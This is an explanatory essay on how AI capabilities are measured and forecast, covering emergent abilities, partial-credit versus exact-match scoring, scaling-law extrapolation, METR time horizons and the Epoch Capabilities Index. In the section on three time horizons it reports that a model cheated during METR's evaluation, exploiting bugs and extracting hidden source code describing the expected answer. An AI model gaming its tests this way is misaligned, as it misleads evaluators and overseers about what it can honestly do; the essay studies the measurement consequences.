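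1. The model gives the correct option a log-probability, which reflects how likely the model is to write that option out of everything it could write.
2. Exponentiating this gives an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the options on the question gives the correct option's share.
4. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct option has the largest share.

In symbols, the third step is

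$$p_{\text{share}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

Researchers tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between compute and score within each family. A correlation of 1 means that every increase in compute raised the score. On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities does not change the order of the models, so the figure stayed the same. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options lowered the figure to about 40 percent. Converting the resulting shares into a Brier score made little difference, and converting them into accuracy lowered the correlations further.

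An invented question with four options shows how this happens.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a tempting wrong option | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Probability of each other option | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Correct option's share | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Answer | right | wrong |

The larger model is twice as likely to write the correct option, so that option's log-probability improves. But the probability of the tempting wrong option increases even more, and the model's answer changes from right to wrong. The Brier score also gets worse because it depends on the options' relative probabilities. This might happen if a model learns what sort of answer a question calls for before it learns which answer is true.

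Someone who could perfectly predict the probability of the correct option still would not know whether the model would answer correctly, because that also depends on the probabilities of the incorrect options. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rise together with compute. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. The probability of the correct option is the most predictable surrogate for the task score partly because it leaves out the incorrect options.

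The last drop, from shares to accuracy, overstates the problem. If a question switches from wrong to right once and stays right, its accuracy follows compute as regularly as a yes-or-no score can. But if the models are evenly ranked by compute, the correlation between accuracy and compute exceeds 0.75 only when the switch occurs within the middle half of them. The drop from 90 to 40 percent does not have this flaw, because both measures can take intermediate values.

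Correlations for single questions are also weak evidence of how accurately someone could forecast a benchmark's average score. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability between wrong options do not cancel out in the average, because a shift changes accuracy only if a wrong option is close to overtaking the correct one. The average therefore depends on the wrong options, but it could still follow a regular curve. They cite Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends after averaging over dozens of benchmarks.

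The three researchers who wrote *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also worked on this paper. In 2023 they had used the Brier score as their graded measure for multiple-choice tests, but now they reported that it was not enough to restore predictability. The two results do not strictly conflict, since a smooth curve can still be hard to extend. But on multiple-choice scores, the later paper supports Wei's doubt. It suggests forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, and leaves open whether this can work.

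### Forecasts from models that only guess

A developer worried about an ability that no existing model has must forecast it from models that all score at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) attempted such a forecast by fine-tuning models, or training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss, and so at an earlier stage of scaling, than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, this happened even earlier.

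They described the score as a flat line that bends upwards at a loss of E:

$$\text{score} = A \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

Here L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the chance score and A is the slope after the bend. The position of the bend depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where k, α and C are constants. After fitting these to many fine-tuned models, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which models will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

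The researchers fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the actual bend (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). They then removed the more advanced checkpoints from the fit to see how early the method would have worked.

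| Test | Greatest lead, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

This is a real improvement over extending a flat line. The forecasts reach only a short way ahead, though, and Snell and colleagues contrast this with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported. A tolerance of 0.1 nats is also generous for large models. By the paper's conversion, about 0.15 nats separates the LLaMA 2 model with 70 billion parameters from one with about 325 billion. For smaller models, the same difference in loss corresponds to a smaller difference in size, and many of the errors were well below that tolerance.

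The researchers already knew where the bends were and compared several versions of the formula on the same four tests, so the version they preferred may do somewhat worse on new tasks. On GSM8K, one forecast failed although an earlier one had succeeded, probably because of noise.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the outcome. On APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, the LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04 percent of the problems and the largest solved 0.16 percent. They predicted that models of this family would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They did not have the larger model, trained on the same data, that they would need to check this.

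They also scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a graded measure based on probabilities, and the sudden rise remained. This agrees with the Zhipu team's finding on MMLU.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for trends hidden by the flat average scores of models below the emergence threshold. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions by how well the models below the threshold had done on them. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The average hardly moved while one group was improving and the other getting worse, then rose sharply once both were improving.

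One of the hard questions asks what the second law of thermodynamics says about where heat "doesn't flow from". On average, smaller models gave the correct option a probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to an option that would be correct if "doesn't" were removed from the question. A model that learns some physics but doesn't account for the negation would do worse than random guessing until it learns to handle the negation too.

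Part of this pattern could arise without any new knowledge. If small models tend to choose option A regardless of the question, questions whose answer is A will fall in the easy group. As this bias fades in larger models, scores drop on the easy questions and rise on the hard ones, while the average stays at chance.

To forecast accuracy, Wu and Lo divided the questions into three groups by difficulty. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups, extended both past the threshold, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. They tested the method on MMLU, an arithmetic task and a task with questions in Persian. On MMLU, it predicted the later rise in accuracy, while a single S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models did not.

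However, they identified the threshold by hand from a plot that included the larger models. This let them use every model up to the point where accuracy began to rise sharply. A forecaster with less compute might have seen only the fall. They also chose the types of curve after seeing the pattern. For the hard questions they used a quadratic, which must keep rising once it has turned upwards, so much of the predicted rise comes from that choice.

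### How often scores follow a simple curve

A method that works on a few well-known benchmarks may not work on most tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used to test their models. On 18 of them (39 percent), the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the score got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

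Lourie and colleagues classified existing results and made no forecasts, so the 39 percent does not measure how often forecasts succeed. Not all of the other 61 percent count as emergent. A task with noisy scores may need more questions, and one with no trend may need a wider range of models. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in another group's results but showed one in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range of losses.

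The trend in scores also depends on how the task is set up. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one of the two sets of results and followed a clean curve in the other. The two groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. The incorrect options could explain such a discrepancy, because removing a tempting one can change the same model's answer.

The choice of text used to measure the loss can also reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a question-answering task, models trained on one collection of text appeared to improve sooner than models trained on another, but the order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on program code instead of ordinary web text. Because of such differences, they advise researchers to check for a regular trend in their own setting before relying on one.

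Berti and colleagues cite a study by Ye and colleagues that found emergent abilities harder to predict than other abilities, but not entirely unpredictable. Berti and colleagues also describe work on proxy tasks, simpler tests on which small models' scores correlate with the abilities of larger ones.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses a model's size and its scores on some benchmarks to estimate a few underlying capabilities, then uses these to predict scores on benchmarks left out of the fit. It reports more accurate predictions than an earlier method based on scaling laws. This could help predict how existing models will score on a new test, which is a different problem from forecasting a larger model's scores.

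### Poorly tuned small models and long extrapolations

Wei's procedure begins with a forecast of the loss, which is usually the easier step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that even this forecast can fail if researchers don't tune their small models carefully. Tuning means searching for good settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they found no usable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

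Small models need more searching because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9 percent of random combinations of settings brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best loss, compared with 28.1 percent for a model with 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one good combination for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger. A researcher who tries the same small number of combinations at every size will tend to underestimate how well the smallest models can perform, which distorts the curve.

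Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate the loss, even if the law is real. Errors grow in the same way when researchers extrapolate success rates. Suppose a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power of compute, as in OpenAI's formula. The table shows the predictions for slightly different exponents.

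| Exponent | Success rate with 10 times the compute | Success rate with 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 0.30% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.56% | 19% |

On a test with 100 such problems, all three models with ten times the compute would probably score zero or one. A researcher could not tell from those scores which exponent was right, although the forecasts for the largest model differ by a factor of five. Massive sampling helps, but it cannot correct for badly tuned small models or for an exponent that changes with scale, as in Hu and colleagues' accelerating tasks. OpenAI credited its forecasts to infrastructure and training methods it had designed to behave predictably across scales. Outside researchers mostly have to work with published models whose developers had other aims. Schaeffer and colleagues chose Pythia for their 2025 backtests because they knew of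 no other public model family with enough checkpoints, a wide enough range of compute and known amounts of training text.

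## Scores of AI agents in 2025 and 2026 under different scoring rules

Much of the current debate about the pace of AI progress relies on tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a terminal. An agent may take hundreds of actions on one task, and one wrong action can spoil the result. The choice between all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit therefore affects agents' scores even more than it affected GPT-3's scores on arithmetic.

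### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 everyday and professional computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files a travel expense claim and has to follow guidelines, match receipts in an inbox to bank charges, react to an email that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

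The first OSWorld scored each task only as pass or fail. XLANG Lab considered this too coarse for long tasks, where an agent can do most of the work and still score zero. The new version checks the final state of the computer at an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score is the average credit earned, while the completion rate counts only the tasks on which every checkpoint passes. The lab still treats completion as its main measure.

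| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3, one action per step | 4.6% | 22.3% |

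In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a partial score of 72.6 percent for the new model on OSWorld 2.0. The comparable partial score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is 54.8 percent. Comparing OpenAI's figure with the 20.6 percent success rate that Opus 4.8 reached in June would wrongly suggest that agents had more than tripled their success rate in a few months. Even the comparison of partial scores is inexact, because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access.

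An agent's completion rate cannot be calculated from its average partial score. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026), a paper on robots, gives the example of a robot that lifts four objects but puts none of them in the right place, and so scores 64 percent without completing the task. A robot that finishes 64 percent of its tasks and scores zero on the rest has the same average. Steel.dev, a site that collects agents' results, lists an agent from the company Simular with a partial score of 73.0 percent on OSWorld 2.0, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's, and a completion rate of 28.25 percent. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 and 41.7 percent, but with modified tasks and grading. Both companies reported their own results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the completion rate in its chart of the benchmark.

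The two scores can also rank agents differently. Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5, but its partial score was slightly lower because GPT-5.5 earned more credit on the tasks it failed (42 percent on average, against 38). XLANG Lab concludes that the Claude Opus models' advantage is in turning progress into finished tasks. That may be true, but Opus 4.7 completed only about six more of the 108 tasks than GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

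These results also show how badly the independence assumption behind the p^L formula can fail. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 54.8 percent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete fewer than one task in ten million, but it completed one in five. Reaching that rate with independent checkpoints would require a 94 percent chance of passing each one. Agents evidently get nearly everything right on some tasks and very little on others, so a completion rate can't be estimated by raising the partial score to a power.

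### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, scores tasks as pass or fail and converts the results into a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the task length as the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

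Gregory Lewis gives the formula in an essay of August 2026, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. It can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\alpha}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and α determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80 percent:

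$$h_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\alpha}$$

An agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is always shorter than its 50% horizon, since agents are more reliable on shorter tasks. The gap is largest for agents whose success declines slowly as tasks get longer. In 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report quoted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Together these imply that α, the steepness of the decline, is about 0.81.

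The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and an agent usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do any two-hour job, because the test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

Someone who wants to delegate work without checking it would care more about a 99% horizon. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish such figures because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the horizon at high reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

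### Why the horizon can double when accuracy barely moves

Suppose a task consists of n steps, all of which must go right, and an agent succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.99 to the power of n, which falls to one half at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99} \approx 69$$

At 99.5 percent per step, the same calculation gives a horizon of 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, even though accuracy rises by only half a percentage point. A time horizon uses the exact match formula in reverse, solving for the task length at a fixed success rate instead of measuring the success rate at a fixed length, as a benchmark does.

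| Success per step | 50% horizon in steps | Success on tasks of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 13% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 37% |
| 99.75% | 277 | 61% |
| 99.875% | 554 | 78% |

If a developer releases these four agents a year apart, their success per step will level off, their horizon will grow exponentially, and their scores on 200-step tasks will rise by 24, 24 and 17 points.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, makes the related argument that small gains in single-step accuracy can compound into large gains in the length of task a model can complete. Improvement that looks negligible on short tests may therefore matter a great deal to people who want to delegate long tasks.

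### Whether the failure rate is constant

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied similar reasoning to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, also from 2025. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then has a half-life, as a radioactive substance does:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

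If long tasks were chains of subtasks, and failing any one subtask meant failing the whole task, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

METR's curve has two adjustable parameters and Ord's has one, so his model predicts that the 80% horizon is always about a third as long as the 50% horizon. The table compares the two curves for GPT-5.

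| Success rate | Task length on METR's curve | Task length with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes |

On tasks ten times as long as GPT-5's time horizon, METR's curve predicts a success rate of 13 percent, while Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts 0.1 percent. GPT-5 seems to fail more often than Ord's model predicts on short tasks and less often on long ones.

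A test on mathematics problems gives the half-life some support. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) sorted 50 problems by how long people take to solve them and compared those times with GPT-5.4's success rate. With the problems in four to six groups, an exponential decline explained more than 98 percent of the variation between groups, but with seven or eight groups it explained only 85 to 89 percent. A close fit to so few averages is weak evidence. The analysis also drops any group in which the model solved nothing, which could hide a steeper decline on the hardest problems.

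METR's repeated runs are harder to reconcile with a constant failure rate. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of a given length carried the same risk of failure, an agent with an even chance of success would succeed in all six attempts on only one task in 64. Even on 90-minute tasks, the shortest in this range, it would do so on only about 7 percent. GPT-5's failures therefore depended mostly on which task it was given.

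Differences between tasks would also explain why GPT-5's curve departs from Ord's. If some tasks carry a higher risk of failure per minute than others, the agent soon fails at the high-risk tasks, and its successes on long tasks come mainly from the low-risk ones. The average success rate then falls quickly at first and slowly later, even if the risk per minute is constant within each task.

On OSWorld 2.0, success on tasks of up to about two hours also fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. GPT-5.5 completed 24 percent of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, 19 percent of those that take 45 to 90 minutes, and 17 percent of those that take 90 to 137 minutes. At a constant failure rate, a success rate of 24 percent at half an hour would fall to 6 percent at one hour and about 1 percent at an hour and a half. None of the four models in this comparison completed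 any of the 17 tasks that take people more than 163 minutes, but a model with a true success rate of 10 percent would also fail all 17 about one time in six.

Sinha and colleagues found a reason why the failure rate might rise during a task. They gave models the plan and the necessary knowledge, so the models only had to carry out a long series of simple steps. Accuracy per step still declined as the series went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes. This effect was weaker in models that reason before answering.

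Agents can also notice and repair a mistake, which the simple formula rules out. They seldom tried on OSWorld 2.0, where recovery and repair took up less than 7 percent of the activity of every agent XLANG Lab analysed. An agent that learned to check its work could have a much longer horizon even if it made as many mistakes as before. The per-step calculation therefore shows how steady improvement could produce exponential growth in the horizon, but doesn't establish that it did.

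### Three time horizons for one model

A pass-or-fail score also requires deciding what counts as passing. METR (2026) had to decide this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

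| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The difference comes entirely from how METR treats the same set of attempts, but it equals about 18 months of industry progress if horizons double every four months.

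The effect is so large partly because METR had few long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, so how METR treats a few attempts can move the point where the curve passes 50 percent. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

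None of the three rules is right for every purpose. An employer who wants software that follows instructions would count cheating as failure. Someone assessing a model's ability to get around security measures would want to count a break-in to the grading system as evidence of considerable skill. The usual rule may underestimate a model, since the model might have solved some of these tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

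The software that connects a model to a test can affect its score as much as the scoring rule does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on the same set of unfamiliar game-like environments. The model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. The difference shows how much the model's measured ability depends on the memory available to it.

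METR extended its task collection in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The update also includes tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

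That last result has the same limits as GPT-3's zeros on an arithmetic test, since a count of useful designs doesn't show whether the models came close to producing one. Ratings of each design's quality could show this, if METR's staff could agree on what makes one bad evaluation better than another.

### Minutes, raw scores and index points

Lewis, who wrote his essay as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues that none of the usual measures of general AI capability has meaningful intervals. In Stevens's terms, they are not interval scales of capability, so they cannot show how fast AI is improving or whether progress is speeding up.

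His main example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. METR put their 50% horizons at 293 and 719 minutes, respectively. If capability is proportional to minutes, the 426-minute increase is a larger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the step is about 40 percent as large as all earlier progress.

Any quantity that grows exponentially has this property. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gain over the latest four months always equals everything gained before. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling counts equally. Lewis finds that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost in a straight line with the raw score, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. One doubling corresponds to about six percentage points, so the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, or about eight points on the test.

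He suggests that the exponential may come from using human completion times to measure the tasks. The time someone needs tends to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to their ability. For instance, METR's own engineers completed tasks from its code about ten times faster than the people hired to provide the completion times. If so, a steady gain in a model's ability would appear as exponential growth in minutes. A task's measured length would also depend on whose time was used, although using faster or slower people would mostly shift the whole curve without changing its doubling time.

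METR's scale is reasonable because an exponential fitted the horizons of models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also saw no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped trend would require. Horizons are measured in minutes of human work, which have a true zero and equal intervals, so the claim that the horizon doubles every four months is meaningful and later measurements can contradict it. Lewis's objection applies to treating minutes as units of capability, which METR itself warns against.

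The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a different approach by combining about 50 benchmarks and 200 models into one scale. Lewis gives its formula as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch estimates all these values together from published scores. The index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, which is useful because most benchmarks distinguish between models only over a limited range of ability.

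The logistic function σ determines the intervals. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, a rise from 95 to 99 percent counts as much as a rise from 50 to 84 percent. If σ were a straight line, the second rise would count more than eight times as much as the first. In Epoch's comparison, a straight line with cut-off ends (R² = 0.868) fitted the data as well as the logistic curve (R² = 0.864), so the data give little reason to prefer one set of intervals to the other. According to Lewis, the logistic curve is the conventional choice, and Epoch treats the index as proportional to capability, or at least to how impressive a model is, but concedes that other things people care about may not be proportional to it.

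He admits that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so a plot of ranks looks similar to a plot of points. But the choice of scale greatly affects particular comparisons. Measured in minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On an early version of Epoch's index, it was about twice as large, and many people thought it was smaller.

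### The apparent acceleration of 2024

Both Epoch's index and METR's horizon rise faster from 2024. Lewis argues that the two measures may share a flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a real change. Developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, around the time researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These benchmarks might separate reasoning models unusually well and so exaggerate their progress.

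Lewis finds that, in Epoch's index, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. METR's short tasks come from a set called SWAA, and most of its longer ones come from a set called HCAST. The raw score began to rise faster at about 25 percent, when models had mastered most of the short tasks and were moving on to the longer ones. Lewis suggests that HCAST tasks have higher discrimination, which would make steady progress look faster once models reached them.

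Higher discrimination alone would not have this effect on a test whose tasks vary widely in difficulty. As with any benchmark of yes-or-no questions, how fast the score rises depends mainly on how closely the tasks are spaced in difficulty, rather than on how abruptly each one goes from failure to success. The rise speeds up only if the later tasks are closer together in difficulty, or if the tasks in each set are so similar that the set behaves like a single item. Lewis also finds that METR has slightly too few short tasks, which would slow the early rise of the raw score. This should have much less effect on the horizon, because METR's formula uses the length of each task.

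His strongest evidence is an experiment with METR's data. When he changed the results so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task, its time horizon fell by about 25 percent, although a model that gets better at easy tasks should not appear less capable. The horizon fell because METR fits one curve to all the tasks. Perfect results on the short tasks make that curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. The experiment shows that the curve doesn't fit both short and long tasks well, but it covers only one model's horizon and does not show that the trend changed direction for the same reason.

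The case against Epoch's index is weaker because the formula estimates each benchmark's discrimination and corrects for it. The correction works if all benchmarks follow the same logistic shape, which Lewis doubts. He also acknowledges that the older benchmarks may have low discrimination only because most models tested on them score near the top, and that he had to look up some release dates himself. He calls the evidence "far from conclusive", since the same pattern would appear if the index were working correctly.

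The WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration, while Epoch found one in a subset of mathematics benchmarks. Lewis takes both results as support for his view, since WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination and most of the mathematics tests date from 2024 or later. Both results would also fit a real acceleration limited to mathematics and similar subjects.

Models that lag behind the frontier could provide a better test of whether the acceleration is real. The leading models reached the longer METR tasks in 2024, so the effect of the date can't be separated from the effect of the change in tasks. Weaker models reached the same tasks later. If their progress also sped up at a score of about 25 percent, whenever they got there, the tasks would probably be the cause. If it sped up in 2024 regardless of their score, the acceleration would probably be real. Until someone makes this comparison,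 the agreement between the two measures supports an acceleration less strongly than it seems to, but there is no good evidence that the acceleration is an artifact.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by Zvi, summarises a METR report from November 2026 on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It measured this in points on Epoch's index, so the estimate depends on treating a point near the top of the scale as the same amount of progress as one further down. The estimate compares two slopes, so a different choice of intervals could shrink the acceleration or make it disappear.

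Measurements of practical work don't need a general scale, and they suggest slower progress than the benchmark trends. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR's trend could still be accurate for METR's tasks, since work inside a company is messier and harder to check. But people usually extrapolate that trend to predict when AI will be able to do this messier work.

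## The case for all-or-nothing measures of ability

Strict scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, but on many tasks only a fully correct answer is useful. Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. He grants that 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but he thinks partial credit for 37 would not help to test whether a model can add, and that any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. He also argues that metrics should reward the behaviour people want, because researchers optimise their models for benchmarks.

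The argument's premises are that having an ability means being able to do the task, and that on many tasks a partly correct answer is a failure. If both are true, exact match measures the ability itself on those tasks. A sudden jump in exact-match accuracy then means that the model gained the ability suddenly, even if its accuracy on individual digits or the probability it gave the correct answer improved smoothly.

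### Tasks that allow no partial success

Computer programs fit the second premise well. A program that fails one of its tests may go wrong whenever the same situation comes up in use. The share of tests it passes can also be badly misleading. Suppose a program must decide whether a number is prime and is tested on the numbers from 1 to 100. A program that always answers "no" passes 75 of the 100 tests, because only 25 of those numbers are prime.

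A single failure can also ruin a plan when each step depends on the one before. A traveller who catches four trains but finds that the fifth does not run on Sundays does not reach their destination. The computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly writes in his essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* that one mistake in a long chain of reasoning can throw off everything that follows.

How much a single error matters also depends on how the answer is used. A program that fails one test may still be useful to a programmer who can fix the faulty line in five minutes. The same error could be disastrous if a system runs the program without anyone checking it.

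Usefulness is also a stricter standard than exact match. A bookkeeper has no use for a calculator that gets one sum in five wrong, so GPT-3's rise from 8 to 80 percent on three-digit sums did not make it useful for bookkeeping. Wei's argument actually supports setting a required success rate, perhaps 99.9 percent for a calculator and much lower for a tool whose answers people can easily check. A model would then gain the ability when it reaches that rate, which may be well after the steep part of the curve.

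Exact match also involves some arbitrary choices, such as whether to accept "38.0" or "thirty-eight". And some graded measures avoid the choice Wei objects to. For example, scoring a model by the probability it assigns to 38 doesn't require deciding how much credit to give 37.

### What partial credit can reveal

The case for graded measures is that some wrong answers are closer than others. For 100 + 278, Quanta Magazine remarks, 376 seems a much more accurate answer than −9.34. A graded measure counts this difference, so it can show that a model is improving while its exact match score is still zero. If the ability is dangerous, developers could use this early warning to prepare.

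A close answer is not always better than a wildly wrong one. Anyone can see that −9.34 is not the sum of two positive numbers, but a wrong answer of 376 could easily go unnoticed and end up in a budget. If people check answers only for plausibility, the model with the better digit score may do more harm.

An early warning also requires a known link between the graded score and success. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper does not explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable. Attempts to forecast success from smaller models have so far worked only for some tasks, and often over short ranges.

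For some purposes, a graded score can be useful even if it doesn't predict when a model will succeed. If the score rises on a dangerous task, a developer has reason to test the next model more thoroughly. Relying on graded scores this way can cause false alarms, because a score can rise and then level off while the model is still far from succeeding.

### A model that gets four of five digits right

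Adding 21,342 and 35,485 gives 56,827 and requires one carry, because 4 + 8 in the tens column makes 12. If a model misses the carry and answers 56,727, it gets four of the five digits right, so it scores 80 percent on per-digit accuracy and zero on exact match.

The answer is useless for balancing accounts, but it is an excellent estimate, off by less than 0.2 percent. The digit score would be just as high for 16,827, which is a terrible estimate. The share of correct digits therefore suits neither purpose, and a test should use exact match for accounting and the size of the error for estimation.

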